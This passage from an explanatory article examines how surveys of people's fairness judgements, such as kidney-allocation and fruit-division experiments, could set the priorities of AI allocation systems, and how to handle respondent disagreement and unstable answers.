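# Surveys of fairness judgements as a source of values for AI systems, and what to do when respondents disagree

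## What does it mean to take an AI system's values from a fairness survey?

In a fairness survey, researchers describe a limited good and the people who want it, and ask respondents how much each person should get. Such a question is an allocation problem, and using set questions to get people to state their judgements is called elicitation. Economists have used the answers to test theories of justice. Some computer scientists propose also using them to set the priorities of a program that has to hand out the good, so that its designers would not have to write those priorities themselves. This is a form of value learning, which means inferring what a system should aim for from human judgements or behaviour.

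Kidney exchange is a concrete case. In an exchange, patients whose friends or relatives are willing to donate but incompatible with them trade donors. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to work out who gives to whom, because there are too many combinations for a person to search. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes a pool of three patient–donor pairs. One patient has blood type A and a donor of type B. The other two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one of the type-B patients goes without a kidney. The standard algorithm looks for the largest number of transplants, and either swap gives two. Which type-B patient gets a kidney therefore depends on details of the solver, the software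 that searches for the best match.

Suppose one of the two patients is 30 years old and the other is 70. The designers could decide whether age matters, or leave the decision to a committee, as most working exchanges do when they set priorities. Freedman and colleagues instead asked members of the public and used their answers to break ties of this kind. They present the result as a proof of concept and advise against using their specific numbers in a real exchange.

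### Five steps from question to decision

A project of this sort has five steps: choose the cases, collect answers, fit a model to them, derive a rule, and apply the rule to new cases. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) follows much the same sequence for a self-driving car that cannot avoid a fatal crash. At every step, somebody has to make a choice that the respondents' answers do not settle.

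When designers choose the cases, they also decide what respondents learn about each patient. Freedman and colleagues let an earlier group of respondents propose the attributes. An interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), went further and tailored the cases to each person. The interviewer asked which patient features mattered, and a short script then built a comparison in which two of those features favoured different patients. The researchers expected such comparisons to be difficult, and a survey of hard cases will presumably produce more disagreement than a survey of ordinary ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that its stylised dilemmas leave out clinical compatibility, logistics and regulation, so its results bear on value judgements and not on how a system would perform in a hospital. Some omissions are deliberate. If the patient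 descriptions never mention race, the algorithm cannot learn to use it directly, though Freedman and colleagues concede that subtler bias may get through.

Anyone running a survey must decide what form the questions take and whom to ask. The usual form is the pairwise comparison, in which respondents pick the better of two options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want a format that is natural to answer, informative about people's values and usable by a machine. An open text box is natural and informative but hard for a machine to use, while sorting options alphabetically would be easy and machine-readable but would reveal nothing about values. The choice of respondents has varied between projects. Freedman and colleagues recruited paid online workers. Noothigattu and colleagues had over 18 million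 comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to a public website, the Moral Machine. WeBuildAI, a project to allocate food donations, worked with 18 people from the groups involved, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations.

Fitting a model turns the answers into numbers. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score p and assumes that people choose option i over option j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Freedman and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary patients and 100 respondents for each pair. Respondents choose patient a over b 63 times and over c 72 times, and they choose b over c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores affect these probabilities, so a's score can be fixed at 1.00, which gives fitted scores of 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 choices, close to the actual counts but not equal to them, because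 two adjustable numbers cannot in general reproduce three observations.

Chatbot developers apply the same formula to a much larger set of options. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developers use their choices to train a reward model, a learned function that scores any possible output by how much people would probably prefer it. They then adjust the chatbot towards replies with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters really do disagree, fitting one score goes beyond estimation, because it also sets a trade-off between their values and hides how that trade-off came about.

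The designers can also fit a separate model to each person. WeBuildAI did so, as *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) recounts, using eight features such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation. Deriving a rule then requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such procedures, and one of its basic lessons is that the choice of procedure can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

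| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each of the three options wins under a different voting rule. The Borda rule awards two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, which compares options two at a time and discards the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle. WeBuildAI used Borda, and *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests it as one possibility among several for combining AI models that different groups have contributed.

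Freedman and colleagues fitted one set of scores to everybody's answers and used the scores as priorities, instead of holding a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this involves no explicit aggregation, but Freedman and colleagues regard the fitting as a way of aggregating. Noothigattu and colleagues' second objection seems more serious. If people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much.

 

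(Correction: the last sentence should begin "Their second objection is the more serious one:"; the words between are a slip.)

The formula counts how many people choose an option, not how strongly they prefer it. If everyone thought the young patient only slightly more deserving, the ratio of the scores would still be enormous.

Applying the rule to new cases requires going beyond the survey answers. A survey that describes patients as either 30 or 70 years old yields no score for a 50-year-old, so the designers must ask about more ages or assume a pattern between the two. Noothigattu and colleagues assume a pattern, a weighted sum of features, because a self-driving car could meet endlessly many situations. They would use the rule only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and only if the law doesn't settle the case.

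### Asking about cases instead of principles

Designers could program a principle instead of using a survey, but they would have to choose which one. The utilitarian rule chooses the division with the largest total benefit. The maximin rule chooses the division in which the worst-off person does best. A third rule maximises the Nash product, the product of everyone's benefits, which favours balanced outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben are to share twelve doses of a medicine, and each dose would give Ann three units of health or Ben one.

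| Doses (Ann, Ben) | Ann's benefit | Ben's benefit | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 108 |
| 3, 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 |

The utilitarian rule gives Ann all the doses, the Nash product splits them equally, and maximin gives Ben nine. With a single kidney, if benefit means what the transplant adds, whoever doesn't receive it gets zero, so maximin and the Nash product both end in a tie. If benefit means years of life remaining, maximin gives the kidney to whoever would be worse off without it.

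Freedman and colleagues see no good way to justify insisting on one moral theory when ethicists support so many. They add that general theories are too vague to implement, since a computer programmed to minimise harm might calculate that killing all humans would achieve this. Asking people to judge specific cases avoids some of these problems because, according to Halpern and colleagues, people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it. But a choice between two patients comes without a reason, and a system that has learned only from choices may have picked up some surface feature that fails in new situations. The kidney project therefore used a compromise in which respondents named the relevant features before anyone compared patients.

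Cases can also be used to test principles. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) did this by asking respondents to divide grapefruit and avocados between two people and comparing the answers with what various rules prescribe. Maximin and a rival bargaining rule prescribed the same division in the first question, so they had to change one number to tell the two rules apart.

### Judging other people's shares

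Yaari and Bar-Hillel wanted considered judgements from disinterested people, and their respondents would get none of the fruit. Asking people what they want for themselves is different. If everyone who needs a kidney asks for one, the designers learn only that kidneys are scarce. An impartial judgement is about who should have the good, and it can conflict with what the same person would prefer as a patient.

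Real projects mix the two. An organisation that receives donated food knows a great deal about need in its neighbourhood, but also gains from a rule that favours organisations like itself. *Equity versus Equality* (2020) treats third parties and involved parties as distinct groups for this reason, in an experiment on whether people divide equally or in proportion to contributions. A stake in the outcome can also give people a reason to misreport. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater who thinks an option deserves 3 out of 10, and expects two others to give it 6, can answer 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove that temptation, but it would also exclude the patients, donors and surgeons whom Freedman and colleagues want involved.

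### Why respondents give different answers

Some answers differ because people misread a question, lose concentration or respond to its wording. If these errors are unrelated to one another, collecting more answers helps, and Noothigattu and colleagues cite the hope that individual moral mistakes will cancel out when answers are combined. Collecting more answers doesn't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

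Other differences come from what respondents believe about the facts. One respondent may think skin cancer in remission is minor, and another may think it likely to kill the patient within a few years. They could agree entirely on how much life expectancy should count and still choose different patients. Freedman and colleagues recommend expert advice on this point. Yaari and Bar-Hillel dealt with it by stating in their questions how much vitamin each person's body would draw from each fruit.

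Respondents may also disagree because their values differ. Two people who have read the question carefully and accept the same prognosis may disagree about whether heavy drinking should lower a patient's priority. Collecting more data will give a more precise measure of that disagreement but won't reduce it.

A count of answers does not show why the answers differ. When 63 of 100 respondents choose patient a, 63 may firmly favour a and 37 firmly favour b, or all 100 may be unsure and lean slightly towards a. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same score in both situations. The distinction matters most for a split judgement, where no answer has a large majority, because better information might resolve a dispute about prognosis but not one about how much a patient's drinking should matter.

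If the program decided only where people agree, it would leave the two type-B patients in the pool of three pairs unranked. One of them would still get the kidney, and the solver's internal details would determine which. If the program instead held back both swaps until respondents agreed, nobody would get a transplant, including the type-A patient, whose claim was never in dispute.

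## Where do people agree about fair division, and where do they split?

The more often people disagree about fair division, the more often an AI system has to decide without clear guidance. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked respondents how to divide fruit, and changed very little from one version of the question to the next. On some versions more than four in five respondents chose the same division, while on others no answer reached 40%, although the quantities in the question were the same.

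Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980, and most were 18 to 23 years old. Yaari and Bar-Hillel attached one question to the end of each applicant's entrance examination and allowed five minutes for it. Respondents usually had five divisions to choose from and could write in another. Each applicant saw only one question, so any comparison between questions is between different groups of people.

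### Dividing by need

In the opening question, Jones and Smith are to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Jones's body draws 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and nothing from an avocado. Smith's body draws 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men care about the fruit only for the vitamin, want as much of it as they can get, and cannot trade afterwards. Respondents had to say how to share the fruit "if the division is to be just".

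Avocados are no use to Jones, so only his number of grapefruit matters. If he gets g grapefruit and Smith gets everything else, Jones gets 100 × g milligrams and Smith gets 50 × (24 − g). Both men get 800 milligrams when g is 8. Of 163 respondents, 82% chose this division.

Another 8% split both fruits evenly. That also leaves the two men equal, but with only 600 milligrams each, because Jones gets six avocados he can't use. A further 8% gave Jones nine grapefruit, and only 2% gave him all 12. Both the utilitarian rule and the Nash product select that last division, because it produces the most vitamin in total, 1,800 milligrams, and the highest product, since 1,200 × 600 is more than 800 × 800.

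In a second version, Smith's body draws only 20 milligrams from each fruit. Jones now has to drop from eight grapefruit to four for both men to get the same amount, 400 milligrams, though nothing about him has changed. Again 82% chose the equal-vitamin division, this time out of 146 people.

Respondents no longer agreed when Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered Smith's rate to 9.1 milligrams per fruit. Giving each man the same amount, about 200 milligrams, then meant giving Jones only two grapefruit, and only 38% of 52 respondents chose that division. Another 27% gave Jones six grapefruit and Smith the rest, 17% split both fruits equally, 12% gave Jones all the grapefruit and 6% gave him eight.

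The three versions differ in how much is lost by making the division equal. Each grapefruit moved from Jones to Smith takes 100 milligrams from Jones and gives Smith 50, 20 or 9.1, depending on the version. At the lowest rate, cutting Jones from six grapefruit to two takes 400 milligrams from him and gives Smith 36. With 52 respondents, the 38% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is not quite certain that fewer than half of such people would favour equality, but the fall from 82% is far too large to be chance. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected people to abandon maximin altogether if Smith's rate fell further, but did not test this.

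### Dividing by taste and by belief

In the tastes question, Jones loves grapefruit and would buy any number of them at up to $1.00 a pound, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. They are in the same income-tax bracket, so respondents had no reason to think Smith would pay less because he was poorer. If what a person would pay measures how much he benefits, the arithmetic is the same as in the first needs question, with 100 units per grapefruit for Jones and 50 units per fruit for Smith.

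Of 122 respondents, 28% gave Jones eight of the 12 grapefruit, the division that 82% had chosen when the question was about vitamins. Another 35% gave him all 12, 24% gave him nine, 9% split everything equally and 4% gave him six. Judgements were clearly split, although 87% of respondents gave Jones more than half the grapefruit.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's price to $0.20. In the needs questions respondents had compensated Smith for a similar drop, but here only 6% of 102 respondents chose the division that would compensate him, which gives Jones four grapefruit. Another 47% gave Jones all 12, 28% gave him eight, 7% gave him six and 12% split both fruits equally. The evidence that people move fruit towards whoever enjoys it more is mixed. The share who gave Jones at least eight grapefruit fell from 87% to 75%, and the new list had no nine-grapefruit option, which 24% had chosen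 before.

*Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992), a later work on similar questions, describes the contrast in general terms. People award more to the recipient who gets less out of each unit when the issue is need, but more to the one who gets more out of it when the issue is pleasure.

In the beliefs question, the two men have no known differences in body or taste. Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F and an avocado none. Smith believes that each fruit contains 50. Nobody can find out who is right. Of 145 respondents, 51% gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the rest of the fruit, so that each man would believe he had 800 milligrams, and 34% split both fruits equally. Another 7% gave Jones all 12 grapefruit, 4% gave him nine, and 4% gave him six, with Smith again getting the rest.

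A simple argument for the equal split is that the fruit's actual content is the same for both men, so their beliefs give no reason to treat them differently. But insisting on the equal split means overruling both men, who would prefer that Jones get nine grapefruit and Smith get three grapefruit and all the avocados. Jones would then think he had 900 milligrams instead of 600, and Smith would think he had 750 instead of 600.

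Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider the reply that Jones, if he is moral, should refuse the exchange, because by his own beliefs it cuts Smith's vitamin from 600 milligrams to 300. By the same reasoning, Smith should refuse too, because he believes it cuts Jones's from 600 to 450. But then each man would be protecting the other from what he takes to be a foolish belief, and it isn't obvious that either has a duty to do that.

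Respondents' comments suggested that many chose eight grapefruit because the two believed totals were then equal and as high as possible. It is hard to say what this equality means, since the two totals rest on contradictory beliefs. Expertise made no difference, as more than half made the same choice when Yaari and Bar-Hillel put the question to 44 professional economists and economics graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it.

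To avoid the complication of overruling both recipients, Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote a question about an inheritance. Jacob has left $1,000 to his sons Reuben and Simeon, and his friend Laban must decide how to divide it. Reuben is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon is equally convinced that it is worth $800. The brothers are not on speaking terms, so neither will ever learn what the other got. Laban can give each son $500, or he can give Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each thinks he has received half. Whichever division Laban chooses, at least one brother would not want to switch to the other. Of 62 respondents, 52% chose the even division and 48% chose the uneven one.

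### Equal benefits, unequal answers

Yaari and Bar-Hillel's first and last questions are both about needs, but respondents answered them differently. Having one rule each for needs, tastes and beliefs would therefore not be enough.

Here each grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F, and each avocado contains 100 milligrams of vitamin G. Jones needs vitamin F, but his body needs half a milligram of G to use each milligram of F. Smith needs only vitamin G. If Jones gets g grapefruit, he needs g/2 avocados to use their vitamin F, and his benefit is 100 × g milligrams. Smith gets the remaining 12 − g/2 avocados, for a benefit of 1,200 − 50 × g milligrams. In the first needs question, Smith's benefit was 50 × (24 − g), which is also 1,200 − 50 × g. The two problems therefore offer the same combinations of benefits.

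The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each combination in the four questions that share this arithmetic. Benefit means what each man would pay in the tastes column, and how much of the vitamin he thinks he is getting in the beliefs column.

| Benefit to Jones, Smith | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs | Two vitamins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 600 | 8 | 9 | 34 | 2 |
| 600, 900 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 23 |
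| 800, 800 | 82 | 28 | 51 | 37 |
| 900, 750 | 8 | 24 | 4 | no such option |
| 1,200, 600 | 2 | 35 | 7 | 38 |

With two vitamins, 38% of 110 respondents chose a combination that only 2% had chosen in the first question. One possible reason is that it splits the avocados, the only fruit both men need, six each, and gives Jones the grapefruit, which are useless to Smith. But the same reasoning in the first question would split the grapefruit six each and give Smith the avocados, and nobody chose that. Yaari and Bar-Hillel leave the reason open. They omitted one option from the list by mistake, but this can't explain why 23% chose 600 for Jones and 900 for Smith, since those respondents could have chosen the equal division.

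Suppose designers train a value-learning model on the answers to the needs, tastes and beliefs questions, with only the benefits in the first column as inputs. Those inputs are identical for the three questions, so the model must make the same prediction for all of them. If it matches the average over all 430 respondents, it will predict that 56% choose the equal-benefit division, which is 26 points too low for needs and 28 points too high for tastes. More answers of the same sort won't help, because the inputs still won't include what distinguishes the questions.

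Designers could label each benefit as coming from need, taste or belief. Yaari and Bar-Hillel accept that this would work for their invented questions, but they doubt that real cases can be sorted so neatly. They cite the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which could count as a need, a taste or a matter of productivity. Their own questions can also overlap. If Jones and Smith would each pay one cent per milligram of vitamin F, their beliefs about the fruit imply that Jones would pay $1.00 for a grapefruit and Smith $0.50 for either fruit. The beliefs question is then very similar to the tastes question, to which people gave different answers. Nor would a label separate the two needs questions, since the model would also need to be told which fruit each man can use and why.

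It is unclear how far these results apply beyond the sample. The applicants were young, had nearly all finished secondary school, and were mostly native-born Israelis, because Yaari and Bar-Hillel used only those who sat the examination in Hebrew. On the first needs question, groups of economists and economics students in Israel and the United States gave almost identical answers. This is some reassurance, though these groups are hardly a cross-section of either country. The inheritance question was put to the economists and economics students, who were older and more specialised than the applicants, so its near-even split is not strictly comparable with the other results.

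The answer lists may also have influenced the results. In the fruit questions about vitamins, each listed division showed how much vitamin each man would receive, which made equal totals easy to spot. The tastes question showed no vitamin totals, so presentation could account for part of the gap between needs and tastes. It probably does not explain the whole gap, because only 38% chose equal totals when Smith's rate was 9.1 milligrams. Respondents rarely wrote in their own answers, but they were evidently willing to, since a majority did so on one question with an unsuitable list.

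### Cases where rival principles coincide

Economists have since run many studies of this kind, in a field called empirical social choice. Gaertner and Schokkaert's *Empirical Social Choice* compares the main theories of justice with data mostly from questionnaire experiments. Much of this work concerns goods that somebody had to produce, where people may have earned different shares. Schokkaert and Overlaet's *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (1989) used a questionnaire similar to Yaari and Bar-Hillel's and found that respondents regarded differences in effort as the main justification for differences in income.

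The economist James Konow compared theories of justice with people's actual views at length in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?* (2003). He also examined how far a single principle, that people are responsible only for what they can control, could explain fairness judgements. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues instead asked how many people hold each of several principles. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about 50 dollars at the time. A random draw decided whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. The students chose how much to invest, were paired with another student over a computer, and proposed a division of their combined proceeds.

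Strict egalitarians divide the total equally. Liberal egalitarians divide it in proportion to what each person invested, because students chose their investment but not their rate of return. Libertarians let each person keep what they produced. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians.

These shares let us work out where such a group would agree. The table applies the three principles to invented pairs that fit the experiment's rules. The last column gives the total estimated share of people who favour the most popular division.

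| A's and B's investment and output | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Support for leading division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 → 400; B: 100 → 400 | 400, 400 | 400, 400 | 400, 400 | 100% |
| A: 100 → 400; B: 100 → 200 | 300, 300 | 300, 300 | 400, 200 | 82% |
| A: 200 → 400; B: 100 → 400 | 400, 400 | 533, 267 | 400, 400 | 62% |
| A: 200 → 800; B: 100 → 400 | 600, 600 | 800, 400 | 800, 400 | 57% |
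| A: 200 → 800; B: 100 → 200 | 500, 500 | 667, 333 | 800, 200 | 44% |

Each person's principles stay the same from row to row, and the rows differ only in whether those principles lead to the same answer. This suggests that agreement on a case can be quite shallow, because people reach the same answer for different reasons and a small change in the facts will make them disagree. Before collecting any answers, designers can work out what the common principles imply for each case and expect a split judgement wherever the implications differ.

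The percentages are rough, with standard errors of seven to nine points, so the 57% in the fourth row could easily be a minority. The students also had their own money at stake. On average they offered the other person 27% of the total, nearly a third of the offers were zero, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three principles required. Cappelen and colleagues therefore could not sort individuals into types. They estimated the shares with a statistical model in which each student weighs fairness against income, and the model included only those three principles.

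A study of Belgian, Burkinese and Indonesian students by Schokkaert, Capéau and colleagues suggests the same conclusion without relying on that model. A majority of the students supported a criterion called no-envy, under which nobody would rather have somebody else's share. Only a small majority supported it when it unavoidably conflicted with a cap on how well off any one person may end up.

### Luck, merit and the cost of equality

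The best evidence on how the source of an inequality affects judgements comes from Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*. They recruited about 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Norway, in samples that largely resembled the adult population in age, gender and region. Neither these participants nor Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents had anything to gain themselves, but only these participants were deciding what real people would be paid.

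Each respondent could move money between two online workers who had completed the same task. One worker had provisionally received 6 dollars and the other nothing. In the first version, a lottery had determined who got the money. In the second, the more productive worker had got it. In the third, a lottery decided again, but every dollar given to the poorer worker cost the richer one 2 dollars, so an equal division left them with 2 dollars each. The table gives the percentage of respondents who divided the money equally.

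| Reason for the initial difference | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 53.5 | 78.4 |
| Higher productivity | 15.3 | 35.6 |
| Lottery, and equalising wastes money | 58.1 | 76.0 |

In both countries far fewer people divided equally when the richer worker had been more productive. The cost of moving money made almost no difference, even though dividing equally destroyed a third of the total. This is consistent with the fruit questions. Almås and colleagues made the richer worker give up two dollars for each dollar that the poorer one gained. The ratio was the same in the first needs question, where Jones loses 100 milligrams for every 50 that Smith gains, and 82% still chose equality. Equality lost most of its support at a ratio of about eleven to one. Together, the two studies suggest that moderate waste does little to reduce agreement but extreme waste can destroy it. Neither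 study tested ratios between five to one and eleven to one, so where the change happens is unknown.

Almås and colleagues used the answers to estimate how common three views are. Egalitarians divide the money equally whatever caused the difference, meritocrats accept inequality that reflects productivity but not luck, and libertarians accept both kinds of inequality.

The estimates for the United States were 15.3% egalitarian, 37.5% meritocratic and 29.4% libertarian. For Norway they were 35.6%, 42.5% and 13.8%. No view had a majority in either country, but fewer than 1% of respondents chose a division in which the worker who started with nothing ended up with more than the other. People who disagree about the best division may still agree on which divisions to rule out, and an AI system could use that agreement.

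Sorting people into three camps probably makes them look more different than they are. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, described pairs of people to 1,602 American adults, giving each person's gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings. Respondents used a slider to divide the combined earnings as they thought fair. Most chose something between full equality and the original earnings, and their choices varied with the pair's education and working hours. Relatively few behaved as strict egalitarians or libertarians. A slider lets people give a little weight to several considerations, which is difficult with a list of five divisions.

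Yaari and Bar-Hillel worried that people might choose differently from how they did in their surveys if the division were real. Hufe and Weishaar tested this in the same study by telling some respondents that one of the people described was real, and that a randomly chosen respondent's decision would set the real person's pay for a month at between 500 and 5,700 dollars. These respondents gave nearly the same answers as those who knew that everything was hypothetical. This result is about divisions of earnings in which the respondent has no stake, and it may not apply to people who are choosing for themselves.

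### Differences between groups of respondents

Agreement about a case also depends on who answers. One measure of the inequality a respondent accepts is the difference between the two workers' final incomes divided by their total. It is 0 for an equal division and 1 if one worker gets everything. In the experiment by Almås and colleagues, it averaged 0.43 for Americans and 0.24 for Norwegians, although both groups faced identical choices. Politics also mattered, but less than country. Conservatives averaged 0.51 and other respondents 0.40 in the United States, compared with 0.32 and 0.19 in Norway. Norwegian conservatives therefore accepted less inequality than American non-conservatives. In both countries, women accepted less inequality than men.

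*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), a review by some of the same economists, reports that people in richer countries are more meritocratic, as are richer people within countries. The economists have since extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, in a study published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the economy*. The working-paper version, *Fairness Across the World* (2025), reports that countries differ mainly over whether inequality that results from luck is fair. Meritocracy is the most common view in the Western world, but egalitarian and libertarian views have substantial support in many countries. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* places Norway and China at opposite ends of the range.

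The students in the study by Schokkaert and colleagues also differed by country. Belgian students came closest to dividing resources equally, Burkinese students gave a large weight to innate capacities, and Indonesian students focused on what each person had produced. A single scale from equal to unequal would not capture these differences.

These differences are large enough to change which cases count as settled. After a lottery, 78% of Norwegians divide the money equally, so a designer who had surveyed only them could reasonably treat equal division as the agreed answer. Only 53.5% of Americans do so when asked the same question about the same 6 dollars. A designer building one system for both countries could pool the samples with equal weight, but the result, about 66%, would not describe either country.

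## How reliable are the answers?

Most of the percentages in the previous section come from people who answered each question once, so we can't tell whether those people would choose differently a week later. Researchers use the term "response instability" when someone gives different answers to the same question at different times.

### Asking the same people again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues measured instability in people's answers to questions about kidney patients. In the larger of their two studies, online participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of imaginary patients, and participants chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their attributes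 to make the repetition harder to notice. The results cover the 52 people who answered at least 300 questions.

For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers measured stability as the share of times a participant picked their more frequent choice. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and someone who picks each patient equally often is 50% stable, the lowest possible score. Average stability was at least 99% on three pairs with an obvious answer and between 86% and 88% on three controversial pairs.

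Boerstler and colleagues report average instability of about 10–18% on controversial pairs across both studies, but the range is 10–14% for the pairs that actually divided participants. Individuals varied widely. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs, and a few split their answers almost evenly on one of the controversial pairs.

These figures make people seem slightly more consistent than they are. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, a researcher who asks them twice will get two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), because either answer may be the unusual one.

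### Telling instability from disagreement

Researchers can distinguish firm disagreement from shared uncertainty by asking the same respondents the same question twice, but not from a single count of answers. Suppose 14 of 100 respondents choose patient B over patient A in the first round. If those 14 firmly prefer B, they will all choose B again. If instead all 100 lean towards A but choose B 14% of the time, only about two of the 14 will choose B again.

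The table works this out for five invented groups of 100 people. It assumes that people's first answers do not influence their second.

| The group | First round, A–B | A twice | Different answers | B twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 firmly prefer A, 14 firmly prefer B | 86–14 | 86 | 0 | 14 |
| All lean towards A, but depart from it 14% of the time | 86–14 | 74 | 24 | 2 |
| 53 firmly prefer A, 47 firmly prefer B | 53–47 | 53 | 0 | 47 |
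| All undecided, with a 53% chance of choosing A | 53–47 | 28 | 50 | 22 |
| 54 lean towards A and 46 towards B, but depart from it 14% of the time | 53–47 | 41 | 24 | 35 |

One of the controversial pairs in the kidney study resembles the last row. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, had waited five years, and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three, and had no dependants. A received 53% of the answers, and average stability was 86%. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this much instability makes it hard to be sure A is the group's choice. That seems right, but most of the near-even split must come from disagreement between people, since participants who were all undecided would have been much less stable. The small sample is a bigger obstacle to concluding that the group prefers A, because with 52 people the margin of error is about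 14 points.

Instability also makes majorities look smaller. If 80 of 100 people lean towards A and everyone departs from their leaning 14% of the time, about 72 will choose A in a single round. Boerstler and colleagues classed a pair as controversial when agreement was below 75%, so this fairly solid majority would count as controversial. Designers who know the rate of instability can correct for it by subtracting 14 from 72 and dividing by 0.72, which gives roughly 80. The correction is crude because it applies one rate to everybody.

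The researchers also checked each participant's consistency by fitting a separate model to their answers from each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This difference is surprisingly small, but the comparison probably understates it, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and were therefore less precise. Even for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without error, models from separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

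Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people again at different times when a question is high-stakes and likely to be difficult. In their data, repeating the questions revealed instability that a single survey would miss. They did not test whether a system trained on repeated answers makes better decisions.

### Why hard questions get unstable answers

The evidence suggests that carelessness does not explain these inconsistent answers. On the pair just described, participants took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). After every choice a window asked them to confirm it, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time.

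How close the two patients were in priority explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each attribute and added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. Participants were less stable when the two scores were close, and on controversial pairs the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43. Some participants may have been indifferent between two patients with similar claims and picked one or the other without changing their views, though the choice would still matter to the patients.

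This creates a difficulty for active learning, in which an algorithm uses earlier answers to choose the next question. It typically asks the question whose answer it can least predict, because that answer is the most informative. Such questions tend to be close calls, where people's answers are least stable. Suppose an algorithm is looking for the number of extra years of life that would outweigh five years on the waiting list, and halves the range of possibilities after each answer. If each answer has a 14% chance of being untypical, the chance that five answers are all typical is only 47%, and a simple halving method never returns to a half it has discarded. More careful methods keep several possibilities open. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore recommends checking the modelling assumptions, and how variable people's preferences and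 answers are likely to be, before using active learning on moral questions.

Respondents can also get easy questions wrong. In 2021, researchers working on advertising auctions told survey participants that an advertisement was fair if two similar demographic groups saw it at similar rates. In their worked example, a 45–55 split was fair and a 25–75 split was not. Participants then judged other splits. The researchers expected mistakes to disappear as the splits moved away from the borderline, but some remained at every distance, and the noise model that best fit the answers had a minimum error rate of 15%.

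An error floor like this distorts the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that choices become nearly unanimous as the gap between two scores grows. If 15% of answers to an obvious question are mistakes, the fitted score of the better option can be at most 85/15, or 5.7, times that of the worse one, however large the real difference. The floor can be much lower, as it was for the kidney participants, who were over 99% stable on easy pairs. The auction researchers used a learning method that tolerates mistakes and tested it by flipping more than a quarter of the training answers. In three of six simulated settings, the resulting auctions still scored above 90% for satisfying the intended fairness rule, but in another the score fell from 100% to 7%.

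### When people change their minds

Some changes of answer are improvements. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney study to find out why people change their answers. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions a few days apart, each with 60 comparisons. On the six repeated pairs, average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%. It was lowest where seven of the eight patient attributes favoured the same patient, and higher where the attributes were evenly divided. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, two-thirds dropped out before the third session, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

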